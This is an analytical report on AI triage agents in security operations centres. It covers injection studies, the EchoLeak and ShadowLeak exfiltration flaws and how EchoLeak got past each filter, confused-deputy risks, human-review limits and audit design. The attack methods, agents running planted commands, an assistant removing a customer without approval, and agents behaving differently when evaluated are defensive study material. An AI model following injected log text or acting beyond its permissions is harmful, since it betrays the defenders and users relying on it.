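The best-known figure for a commercial triage agent comes from its vendor, the security company CrowdStrike (2025), which announced in February 2025 that its Charlotte AI agreed with human triage decisions more than 98% of the time. The humans were CrowdStrike's own analysts, who handle alerts for customers of its Falcon Complete service. The company trained the tool on millions of real triage decisions and developed it with the same service, so the figure partly measures how well the tool learned to imitate those analysts.

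A CrowdStrike press release described the agreement with analysts as "over 98% accuracy". Agreement is different from accuracy because the tool and the analysts also agree when both wrongly close an attack. VentureBeat later wrote that "separate deployments" had achieved over 98% agreement and saved more than 40 hours a week. It didn't name a vendor, but both numbers match CrowdStrike's announcement, so this is almost certainly the same claim and not independent confirmation. CrowdStrike estimated the 40 hours by multiplying the number of alerts by 5 minutes each.

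Even if the 98% figure is correct, it is a poor measure of missed attacks. In the invented SOC, a program that closes every alert would agree with a perfect analyst on 9,980 of 10,000 alerts, or 99.8%. An agent with 98% agreement disagrees on 200 alerts a day, and all 20 attack-related alerts could be among them.

CrowdStrike's alerts come from software on laptops and servers, and a larger share of them may be real. That would make the agreement rate more informative, but even if one alert in ten were attack-related, an agent could miss a fifth of the attacks and still agree with the analysts 98% of the time.

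CrowdStrike's tool may be very good, but its announcement doesn't include the numbers that would show it. A buyer should ask any vendor how many attack-related alerts its test contained, how many of them the agent closed, and what kinds of attack those were. The buyer also needs to know who decided which alerts were attack-related, and whether those people had seen the agent's verdict first. If a vendor can offer only an agreement rate, it either hasn't measured the miss rate or doesn't want to publish it, and the SOC will have to measure the miss rate on its own alerts.

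## When the attacker writes what the AI reads

A live intruder can respond to a triage agent reading the logs, because the intruder writes much of what the agent reads. ALERT-BENCH could not test this because its attack was a recording.

In a SOC, the person under investigation writes part of the evidence. Anyone can type any text into the user-name box of a sign-in page, and the log of the failed attempt will include it. A web browser identifies itself to each site with a line of text called the user agent, which the visitor can set to anything. Attackers can also choose file names and domain names, and they write the phishing emails. Outsiders write some ordinary business data too, such as customer emails and job applications, but few of them are trying to deceive the reader.

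Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that an attacker needs no password to deliver such text, because the SOC's systems record whatever a visitor sends. Altering the text on arrival would be worse than recording it as sent, since investigators need the exact words. According to *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), decoys, the fake resources some SOCs use to attract intruders, increase the exposure. An intruder who can write to a decoy can expect a defender, or the defender's AI, to read what they wrote.

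### Instructions and cover stories

Prompt injection is text placed in data that an AI reads, meant to make it follow an outsider's instructions. It works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the data as one stretch of text. Training makes the model favour the operator's instructions, but nothing enforces the boundary between them and the data.

Suppose the thief who has the finance employee's password puts such text in the user agent of the sign-in. A summary requested by an analyst may leave out the foreign country or describe the sign-in as routine. A triage agent may close the alert, and if it can also disable accounts, it may disable someone else's.

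Text can mislead a model without giving it any instruction. For example, the thief could leave a false but plausible explanation in the log, such as a reference to approved maintenance. This can mislead a new analyst, and it can also mislead a model that ignores every instruction in the log.

### How often it worked

Pandey and Bhujang generated artificial log entries and added an injection to one attacker-controlled field in each of 120 malicious entries. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, then labelled the entries, summarised them or recommended a response. The researchers tried four kinds of injection: blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions, false claims of authority, imitations of the log's own structure, and orders that looked like encoded text.

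Blunt orders never produced a "benign" label, and encoded-looking orders failed at every task. But with no defence, false claims of authority got 68% of the malicious entries labelled benign. Imitating the log's structure corrupted 96% of summaries. These left out the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. None contained an explicit "benign" label, so a program searching for that label would have missed them all.

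The average success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with the strongest one. But these averages include the two kinds of injection that rarely or never worked, and an attacker would choose one that works, so the table shows the most successful kind for each task and defence.

| Task | No defence | Fields labelled as untrusted | Labels and a keyword filter | Labels and a fixed choice of outputs |
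|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 68% | 17% | 22% | 33% |
| Summary | 96% | 75% | 35% | 38% |
| Recommended response | 39% | 37% | 21% | 20% |

Each rate has a margin of error of up to 9 points, so the small differences mean little. The defences clearly help, but at least one attack in six still worked against even the best one. These figures come from one older model and artificial logs, so they are a poor guide to how any current product would perform.

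Canale tested newer models, and fixed strings of instructions barely worked on them either. The strings made Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small Google model, close one extra attack and did not make Gemini 4 close any more. Canale then had another model play the attacker. It wrote text for the fields an attacker controls, saw the verdict and tried again. Without this text, flash-lite closed 19 of 46 attacks. The attacker got it to close 22% of the other 27 on the first attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28 without the text and 17% of the rest after one attempt, and three more attempts did not raise that share.

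The attacker-written texts that worked were cover stories, such as a claim that an engineering team had authorised a debugging tool for an urgent repair. Telling a model to treat log fields as data rather than instructions doesn't stop them, because a cover story can mislead the model with false information without giving it any instructions.

A real attacker rarely sees the AI's verdict, so allowing eight attempts with feedback is generous to the attacker, although a patient one might buy the same product and practice on it. The first-attempt rates are the better guide because they don't depend on feedback. They are based on about six attacks for flash-lite and four for Gemini 4, so the true rates could be quite different. Even so, a vendor's demonstration that its agent ignores a blunt order in a log is very little evidence that the agent can resist attacks.

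Attackers can sometimes get what they need from a "suspicious" verdict instead of a "benign" one. *ALIBI* (2026), a paper on AI tools that analyse malware, notes that analysts work through "malicious" samples first, so a downgrade to "suspicious" delays the response. In the invented SOC, a downgrade of one class could put an attack among the 9,700 alerts that nobody opens.

### When the AI can run commands

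*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested AI agents that can act on what they read. These agents debug cloud systems and are not triage agents, but they read similar logs. Shah planted 32 malicious passages, many of them written like ordinary repair instructions, and ran each one five times on eight models. A harness intercepted every command before it could do harm.

When the agents had permission to investigate and fix problems, how often they issued the planted command word for word ranged from 0% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86% for Llama 3.3 70B, with GPT-4o at 53%. Resistance to injection, like the miss rate, therefore depends heavily on the model.

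Even the 0% needs careful interpretation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the injection in 72% of runs, but in 19% it issued a dangerous command of its own. It issued none in 50 runs on harmless logs, so the planted text probably still influenced it. Llama 3.3 70B, by contrast, issued dangerous commands even without an attacker, in 44% of runs on harmless logs.

### Whether a read-only tool is low-risk

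Read-only tools are safer because an attacker can't use them to run commands. But they can still mislead the analyst who relies on them, as the summaries in Pandey and Bhujang's test did. Log search stayed in the low tier because the model only writes the search and never reads the results. A model that also reads and describes the results is exposed to any text the attacker put in them.

A read-only tool can also leak what it reads. The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Aim Labs, which found the flaw, announced it in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how it worked.

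The attacker sends an employee an email that contains hidden instructions. Later the employee asks Copilot an ordinary question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal files. Copilot follows the email's instructions and puts confidential details into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loads the image automatically, which sends the details to the attacker's server. The employee doesn't have to click on anything, and Copilot needs no permission to send messages.

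Microsoft had safeguards against this, and the attack got past each one:

- A classifier looked for injected instructions, but the email read like a request to its human recipient.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
- The software loaded images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch an outside address on request.

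Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from the Spanish cyber security institute INCIBE, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). EchoLeak proves that such a leak is possible, but Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

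Willison (2025) argues that any system can leak in this way if it combines private data, text from an attacker and a way to send data out. A SOC's assistant almost always has the first two, because it reads confidential logs that attackers partly write. The SOC can remove the third by showing the assistant's answers as plain text, loading no images or links, and blocking the assistant's access to the web. These restrictions make some work less convenient. For example, an agent that opens a suspicious link to see where it leads would have to do so from a separate machine that holds no SOC data.

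*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which OpenAI fixed in August 2025. The service itself, rather than the user's computer, sent the request that carried the stolen data, so a customer's SOC might have seen no trace of it. Hosted tools need particular attention for this reason. A read-only tool that can send data out automatically belongs in the high tier, because the harm follows directly from the attacker's text.

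### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with few permissions manipulates into using its permissions for them. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of a purchasing agent with broad access to an organisation's finances, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can then use the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The records look legitimate because they show a trusted agent doing its normal work.

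An agent with containment rights is an attractive deputy because an intruder usually lacks those rights. If the thief in the finance employee's account plants text that makes an administrator's account look like the source of the attack, the agent may lock out the administrator instead. Every permission check passes because the agent is authorized to disable accounts. An agent that only closes alerts is also a deputy, because it could close the alert about the thief's sign-in, as the thief would if they had access to the SOC's queue.

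If the system doesn't record what the agent read, an investigator will see only that it disabled an account and may assume it made an ordinary mistake.

### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

Narrow permissions are the most dependable defence, because they still hold when the model has been fooled. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to limit autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". The agent's account permissions have to enforce that limit, because instructions alone are not enough. When Shah told the agents to report their findings and run no fixes, seven of the eight models issued the planted command in at most 2% of runs, but Llama 3.3 70B still issued it in 30%. If the agents' accounts had lacked the right to run commands, the planted command would have failed every time.

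Narrow permissions also help when there is no attacker. In an August notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited a case in which an AI assistant booking gym classes removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval and couldn't undo the removal.

Limits on an agent's permissions don't prevent an attacker from misusing the ones it keeps. If a SOC's agent is allowed to disable ordinary accounts but not administrator accounts, an attacker can still use it to lock out an employee.

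Separating reading from acting narrows this further. ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest distinct roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". In a SOC, one agent would read the raw logs and pass on only a few fixed fields, such as a verdict and an account number. A second component, with the containment rights, would see only those fields, so the attacker couldn't give it instructions directly. But the first agent could still be misled into passing on the wrong verdict in the right format. In Pandey and Bhujang's test, false claims of authority still flipped 33% of verdicts when the model could choose only from fixed outputs. Taking the account number from the SIEM's own record of the alert would help, because the model would then never choose the target.

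### Checks outside the model

The acting component can be an ordinary program that applies fixed rules. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, built one for a SOC. The model can only pick from a short list of actions, such as blocking an address or disabling a user, and supply a target. The program checks the target's format and writes the command from a template.

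The researchers staged three attacks against this system, with every action waiting for manual approval. In the password-guessing attack, the model proposed the right block all 36 times. In another, it named the wrong target when it proposed stopping a program, and the researchers report that the format check would have rejected the proposal. In the third, a thief was using a valid account. The model never proposed disabling the account, but four times it proposed blocking the thief's network address.

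Koutidis and colleagues count the third case as a success because the model stayed within its list. That judgment is too generous, because the thief could come back from another address and the account would still work. A format check also can't distinguish the attacker's address from the payroll server's, since both are valid. Fixed rules prevent arbitrary commands, but the SOC also needs a list of machines and accounts that the agent may never act on.

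Rules can also limit verdicts. Canale's rules let the model close an alert only if its stated confidence was at least 0.9 and the detection stage had scored the risk below 0.9. This cut the attacker's eight-attempt success rate from 56% to 30% against flash-lite, and from 17% to 8% against Gemini 4. In the complete design, where one attack raises several alerts, the attacker hid none of the seven attacks it targeted. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert twice, but each of those attacks had another alert that the attacker couldn't reach. Seven attacks is a small sample, but this reason for the result is sound.

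### Treating log text as untrusted

Many products include a filter that checks for injections before the model reads the input. Koutidis and colleagues used a second round of model calls as a filter, which raised the share of malicious inputs caught from 25% to 94.5% and wrongly blocked 1 of 1,000 harmless log lines. But Shah found that Microsoft's filter caught only one of the 32 planted passages and Google's caught none, although both detected the same text outside a log.

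The test material probably explains much of the difference. Koutidis and colleagues took most of theirs from public collections of harmful requests to chatbots, which look out of place in a log, while many of Shah's passages resembled normal operations. Neither result provides much evidence about cover stories, which may contain nothing a filter could flag.

Filtering also takes time. In Koutidis and colleagues' test, the median check took 14 seconds. At that rate, checking the invented SOC's 10,000 daily alerts would take 39 hours of computing, so the SOC would need at least two copies of the filter. The filter would also wrongly block about 10 harmless alerts a day, which analysts could review in 100 minutes.

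The SOC should send blocked alerts to a person, because ordinary software has no reason to write instructions to an AI in a log. If a blocked alert counts as "nothing found", an attacker can avoid investigation by including an obvious injection. An attacker could then use up the analysts' whole day by sending 300 requests containing injections, so the SOC should group blocked alerts by source.

Checking cover stories is a better protection against them. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that the model cite the fields that support a benign verdict. A SOC could go further and let an agent close an alert only if at least one of those fields comes from a source the suspect can't write to. If a log entry mentions approved maintenance, the agent should look for the approval in the company's change records.

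The finance employee's calendar is weaker evidence about her sign-in than it seems. An attacker who controls her account can add a conference to it, and some calendars show invitations from outsiders before anyone accepts them. A booking in the travel agency's records is harder to fake. Requiring an independent record will send more harmless alerts to analysts, because some legitimate activity has none.

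If the agent has no write access to the logs, the original evidence survives for someone else to examine even if an attacker fools the agent. But the agent still has to write notes on tickets, and those notes can carry the attacker's words to the next analyst or agent. Any log text copied into a ticket should therefore be marked as a quotation, and an agent that later reads the ticket should trust that text no more than the log it came from.

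## What human review can and cannot catch

If an agent accepts a cover story or treats an empty search as a sign that nothing is wrong, a person who notices the mistake in time may still prevent harm. In the interviews for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, most SOC practitioners wanted a person to verify a language model's output before it takes effect, but a few admitted that they don't always check it themselves.

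### Before, during or after the verdict

With approval before action, the agent cannot act until a person agrees. Under supervision, the agent acts while a person watches and can stop it. In an audit after action, a person checks some or all of the agent's decisions after they take effect. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend building all three into an agent's workflow. The table applies them to the thief who signs in from Poland while the finance employee is in Portugal.

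| Form of review | What the reviewer sees | When | What they can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | The proposed closure and the evidence attached to it | Before the alert closes | The verdict, before it has any effect |
| Supervision | Searches and verdicts as they appear | While the agent works | Any unfinished step; a fresh closure, within minutes |
| Audit after action | The closed ticket and the stored record of the investigation | Hours or days later | This verdict and future ones, but not what the thief did meanwhile |

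Approval gives the reviewer the most power, but every alert has to wait for a person. Supervision removes that wait, but the reviewer has to follow many investigations at once. The invented SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, or about one every nine seconds. If each investigation took two and a half minutes, as CORTEX's did, about 17 would be running at any moment, too many for anyone to follow. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that supervision depends on vigilance, which research from 1997 had already shown to decay.

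The same book describes people "over the loop", who set the goals and review overall performance. A manager who reads a monthly report on the agent is in this position. The report can show that closures have doubled, but not which of them were wrong unless somebody has opened individual tickets.

### Which decisions must wait for a person

Under the joint guidance, designers or operators decide which actions need approval, and high-impact actions always require it. Agents also shouldn't move from low-risk to riskier work on their own. ASD's ACSC and its partners want agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. These referrals are a useful addition to fixed approval points but a poor replacement for them, because they depend on the agent detecting its own uncertainty. In ALERT-BENCH, the agents that closed alerts after empty searches evidently failed to detect it.

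The agencies don't say whether closing an alert counts as high-impact. The Australian Signals Directorate separately asks for human approval of "high impact or state-changing actions", and closing a ticket changes its state. On that reading, a person would have to approve every closure, and the invented SOC's staff could properly review only 300 alerts a day. But the same document accepts autonomous actions within narrow limits and lists automated triage among the ways to cope with a surge of incidents. A sensible policy would require approval wherever a wrong closure could let an intruder do serious damage before an audit caught the mistake. That would include alerts about sign-ins to administrators' accounts, but not exact duplicates of other alerts.

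### Why a human check might make delegation safe

The argument for delegating verdicts to an agent under human review is that, although the agent will sometimes be wrong, a trained analyst checks its work and can recognise an attack from the evidence, so few errors should survive.

Human review catches an agent's mistakes only if the reviewer has time to look, sees the evidence and not just the agent's account of it, is willing to disagree, and still has the skill to tell an attack from ordinary activity.

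Time is the easiest to test. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. The paper's summary doesn't explain the gap, but the system that needed less review was probably better at signalling which of its answers were doubtful. A SOC therefore can't use accuracy alone to work out how much review an agent needs. Reviewing even 29.6% of its alerts would take the invented SOC nearly 500 hours a day, ten times what its staff have.

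### What the reviewer gets to see

An approver has no basis for disagreeing with a ticket that reads "employee travelling, booking found" unless the screen also shows the booking, which lists Portugal.

An empty search is just as hard to spot if the summary says only "no further suspicious activity". The reviewer needs to see the searches and their results next to the verdict. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend logging both in a form people can read, but warn that agents' logs can be too long and repetitive to extract the useful parts easily. For a ten-minute review, the SOC should put the few records that the verdict depends on at the top and link to the rest.

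There is only weak evidence that asking the agent for a better explanation helps reviewers catch its mistakes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't reliably stop people from accepting wrong advice and sometimes increase their trust in it. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. A security engineer in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* warned that a model can produce a persuasive argument for a wrong conclusion, and an analyst in the same paper added that the sources a model cites aren't always reliable.

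Reviewers also miss errors that are in plain view. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on AI-written clinical notes, cites an experiment in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in them. They noticed omissions about as often as false statements. The paper itself tested language models as reviewers and found them much worse at noticing what a note left out than at checking what it contained. Five kinds of remedy failed to fix this. If the same is true of security tickets, a second model would be a poor safeguard against a summary that omits the destination of a trip.

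### How readily people agree with a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. Many ticket systems create this kind of effort. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing requires a written justification, a tired analyst has a reason to agree that is unrelated to the alert.

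Professionals are susceptible too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
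|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of each gap must exist because correct suggestions helped the readers, so the figures overstate how much wrong suggestions hurt them compared with working alone. The suggestions were also simulated and were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. But even the very experienced readers got more than half of the cases with misleading suggestions wrong.

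The best experiment in security work is the phishing trial by Bono, in which analysts missed 46% of attacks when they saw a false "not malicious" verdict and 17% when they worked alone. The trial rewarded vigilance by giving four points for correctly identifying a phishing email and one for correctly clearing a legitimate one, but pay also depended on speed, as it does informally in most SOCs. Analysts who saw the verdicts spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did, which Bono takes as evidence that they weren't rubber-stamping the agent's "malicious" verdicts. That seems right for escalations, but the 46% miss rate suggests that analysts did rubber-stamp "not malicious" verdicts, which lead to the closed alerts that an audit has to check.

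Little other research is available for comparison. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few studies examine how trust signals change analysts' escalation decisions, and *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* calls for experiments that compare junior and senior analysts under time pressure.

Automation bias may be a smaller problem than these numbers imply. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work that resembled their own jobs. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to check.

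This objection has merit, but it doesn't fit Bono's trial well, because the participants were security analysts doing a familiar task for performance-related pay. A better explanation may be that agreeing was reasonable, since they knew that 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were right. An auditor in the invented SOC who knew that only one in 16,000 closures was wrong would have even less reason to doubt any particular one, but an auditor who always agreed would never find an attack.

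Over-reliance on AI may grow with experience on the job. A SOC manager interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* said people find that the model works, skip a review because it is easier, and then skip it "again and again" until the model is making decisions nobody meant it to make. The practitioners interviewed attributed over-reliance to heavy workloads, exhaustion, inexperience and feeling less personally accountable for a decision shared with an AI.

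A visible mistake makes people more careful, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people oversaw agents whose work sometimes contained a defect that nothing drew attention to. Participants resolved 12 of 24 such defects when the task came directly after an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the paper calls the effect only suggestive. Participants who had missed a defect were often highly confident, and seeing the results of the previous round didn't correct this. A SOC should therefore not rely on reviewers to report that they have stopped paying attention, or expect a warning after an incident to improve reviews for long.

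### Looking for something that is almost never there

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, called this the prevalence paradox in cyber security. According to *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021), Sawyer and Hancock trained 30 students to recognise phishing and then gave them 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Detection was worse at 1%. About 0.006% of the alerts that AIDA would close in the invented SOC would be attack-related, and no experiment described here tested a rate nearly that low.

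Having several people check each alert does not reliably reduce missed attacks. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) combined up to seven people's judgements of the same image. The combined answer usually had fewer errors than an individual's. But in one version of the study, where only 10% of the images were targets, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and pooling didn't help because the majority was usually wrong. Similarly, if three independent reviewers each miss 60% of attacks, a majority vote misses about 65%. A SOC that pays for a second reviewer should investigate whenever either reviewer flags an alert, even though this produces more false alarms.

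### Whether analysts will keep the skill

A reviewer who has stopped investigating alerts may eventually lose the ability to judge them. In Nation Thailand's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?* (2025), Pete Shoard of the advisory company Gartner predicts that foundational analysis skills will erode in 75% of SOC teams by 2030. Gartner's *AI's Double-Edged Sword* predicts that half of enterprises will face irreversible skill shortages in at least two critical roles by then. Shoard gives no measurements to support the 75% figure, which is a forecast and not evidence that skills have already eroded.

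The concern is still plausible. Before the invented SOC bought an agent, its analysts judged 300 alerts a day without one. If they now read only escalations and closed alerts with the agent's verdict attached, they judge none on their own, and a new analyst may never have done so. But a security chief in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* said that a training tool built on a language model had made it much faster to bring new staff up to speed. Whether skills rise or fall probably depends on how much unaided work a SOC keeps. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to test how their defence continues when AI tools fail. A SOC can check both whether it can work without the agent and whether its analysts' skills are declining by switching the agent off for one shift every few months and scoring the analysts on cases with known answers.

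### What a daily sample can show

At AIDA's error rates, the hypothetical SOC's staff would read about 135 escalated alerts a day. That leaves time to re-read about 165 of the roughly 9,860 closed alerts, or about 1 in 60.

Now suppose the SOC has bought a worse agent, which escalates just as many alerts but misses 40% of the attack-related ones. It wrongly closes 8 of these a day, or 56 a week. A random sample of 165 would include about one of them a week on average, and none in roughly four weeks out of ten. If the auditors see the agent's verdict and recognise only 54% of attacks, as in Bono's trial, they will find about one every two weeks.

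Random samples are even less useful for confirming that an agent is good. If a share q of the closed alerts is attack-related, the chance that n random checks find nothing is (1 − q)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true share is below q, the SOC needs this chance to be 5% or less. That requires approximately

n = 3 ÷ q

With AIDA's share of about 1 in 16,000, n is 48,000. At 165 a day, the checks would take nearly ten months, and they would have to find no attack-related alerts. If the agent were exactly as good as AIDA, 48,000 closed alerts would contain three attack-related ones on average, so the SOC would have only a 5% chance of finding none. The vendor may well have replaced the model by then, in which case the SOC would have to start the checks again.

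The audit is still worth doing because it can expose a badly broken agent, and the SOC can stop any attack the audit finds. But when a manager reports "165 closures checked, no errors", that is weak evidence about the miss rate. Even if the agent missed 8 attacks a day, the manager could accurately report the same result on about seven days out of eight.

### Planting attacks

Nearly all closed alerts are harmless, and reviewers can't learn from a harmless alert how the agent treats attacks. The SOC can measure the agent's miss rate much faster by staging its own attacks, because every alert they trigger is attack-related. Its staff or a hired testing team imitate an intruder's steps on the real network, record what they did and when, and then check which of the resulting alerts the agent closed.

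| Planted attack alerts | Wrongly closed | 95% confidence that the miss rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 3 | 7.6% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

An agent that misses 40% of attacks would have a 0.6% chance of catching all ten planted ones. A testing team may need a day or two to plant ten attacks, while the random audit would take about a week to find a single miss.

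A good agent can also fail the test if the pass mark is too strict. An agent with AIDA's miss rate of 3.1% would typically miss about three of 100 planted attacks and would catch all 100 only about 4% of the time. Before running the test, the SOC should decide how many misses it will accept, or the people who want the agent will find reasons to excuse any result.

These limits hold only for attacks like the planted ones, and only if the agent's errors are independent. A hundred slight variations on one password-guessing attack are closer to one test than to a hundred. The team should vary the techniques, accounts and log sources in its attacks, and include more of the kinds that would do the most damage. It should also make the attacks look like ordinary intrusions. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, and a machine named "test-server-1"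 could reveal the exercise to both the model and the analysts.

The SOC can test its reviewers the same way. If it slips ten known wrong closures into the audit queue each month and the auditors catch six, it has a rough estimate of the share of wrong closures its review catches. Planted cases also make attacks less rare in the queue, which might keep auditors more alert, although nobody seems to have tested this in a SOC. If attention fades as quickly as it did in *Looks Fine to Me*, a few planted cases a month will be enough to measure vigilance but won't improve it much.

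### A better use of the same hours

The hypothetical SOC can find more misses in the same 27 or so hours by choosing which closed alerts to re-read. We assumed earlier that 100 of these alerts concern administrators' accounts and contain half of the misses. If the auditors read all 100, they would have 65 reads left for a random sample of the rest. With the agent that misses 40%, the SOC would find about four misses a day instead of one a week.

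The SOC still needs the random part of the sample because it has only guessed where the misses are. An agent might do very well on administrator accounts and very badly on devices that nobody worries about, such as a printer. When estimating the total number of misses, the SOC must also allow for the unequal sampling. The 65 random reads cover 1 in 150 of the remaining closed alerts, so one miss among them suggests about 150 misses in that group, while a miss among the administrator alerts counts as one.

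The auditors should judge some of these alerts before they see the agent's verdict. Bono's control group, which worked that way, missed far fewer attacks but also called 35% of harmless emails malicious. At that rate, 30 alerts judged blind each day would produce about 10 false objections, and a second look at those would take another hour and 40 minutes. The SOC has time to do this for 30 alerts but hardly for all 165. Judging 30 alerts blind also gives each of the six analysts five unaided cases a day, which is some protection against losing the skill of judging alerts themselves.

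The software has to let analysts make a decision before they see its output. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests asking vendors how they prevent automation bias among analysts. A more specific question is whether the product can hide its verdict, explanation and ranking until the analyst has recorded a decision.

After seeing the agent's answer, the analyst may change their mind, and the ticket should keep both answers. If analysts often switch to the agent's answer, either the agent is finding things they overlooked or they are giving in too easily, and a colleague can tell which by reading a few of the cases. The SOC should count disagreements by type of alert and record how each one ended. If an auditor hasn't disagreed with the agent in three months, the SOC needs the planted cases as well as the record to tell whether the agent was right every time or the auditor had stopped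 checking.

### Who answers for a missed attack

In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, a security chief asked, "If an LLM makes a mistake, who is responsible?" and listed the analyst, the SOC manager, the security chief and the vendor as candidates. ASD's ACSC and its partners tell organisations to assign responsibility for errors clearly and to define in their policies who owns the risk. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that accountability should remain with "the human cyber defender", which excludes the software but could refer to several people.

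Responsibility for a wrongly closed alert shouldn't fall to the auditor by default. Someone who re-reads 1 closed alert in 60 can't fairly answer for the other 59, and can answer for the one only if the evidence was visible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* offers a better test, which is whether a system's behaviour can be traced to a person who understood it and could influence it. For a wrongly closed sign-in alert, that person is usually the manager who allowed the agent to close alerts of that type. The vendor may owe the SOC compensation under its contract, but it can't decide how much risk the SOC should accept.

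To be responsible in practice, the manager named in the policy needs to receive the audit results, the disagreements and the results of the planted attacks, and must be able to withdraw the agent's permission the same day without asking the person who bought the agent. Responsibility should also cover the review itself. If the manager gives auditors 18 seconds per alert and one of them approves a wrong closure, the manager is responsible for the error because they set the pace. If an auditor had ten minutes, could see Portugal on the booking and still approved the closure, the auditor made the mistake. The record should distinguish the two cases.

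## Automatic containment and how to undo it

Speed is the best argument for letting an agent isolate machines or disable accounts without approval, because containment often can't wait. If an analyst spends ten minutes deciding whether to cut a hacked laptop off the network, the intruder has the laptop for another ten minutes. A harmless alert, by contrast, does no damage while it waits to be closed.

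### The case for acting at once

Suppose the thief who has the finance employee's password gets into her laptop at 2:00 a.m. and starts a malicious program. The EDR tool raises an alert at 2:05. The analyst on call needs 15 minutes to wake up and sign in, and another 10 to review the evidence, so the laptop comes off the network at 2:30.

That is probably too late. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal groups in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from their first access to another system. This breakout time was 65% faster than in 2024. The fastest group took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion data theft began within four minutes. A triage agent that took two and a half minutes, as CORTEX did, could isolate the laptop before 2:08, well before the average intruder would move to another system but not before the fastest would.

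If the agent takes a laptop offline by mistake, the employee calls the help desk and is soon working again. An attack can be much harder to reverse. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of a year's investigations by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, reports that ransomware groups now target backups and the systems that control sign-ins as well as encrypting files. A SOC that waits for certainty before acting may therefore spare some employees an interruption but suffer a permanent loss.

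The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also worries about speed. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* quotes its July 2026 warning that work that once took attackers weeks can now take minutes, leaving defenders less time to detect and contain it. The NCSC is planning Cyber Shield, a national system of defensive agents. It also wrote a blog post with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists three uses of AI for defenders: hardening systems, improving detection and investigation, and automating mitigation and response.

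### Where speed matters less

The two British bodies recommend automatic containment, but with reservations. *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, a set of unofficial notes on their joint post, lists blocking traffic, quarantining programs and revoking access as responses that could happen with no person involved. The main risk it lists is that a wrong response can do more harm than the attack. The plans for Cyber Shield are also cautious. According to Conventus Law, its agents would work under the control of the organisations that own them, and would start by finding weaknesses and later fix them automatically. Expert Insights' *UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” As Frontier Model Fears Escalate* reports that in early July the NCSC had not yet detected any attacks by fully autonomous AI.

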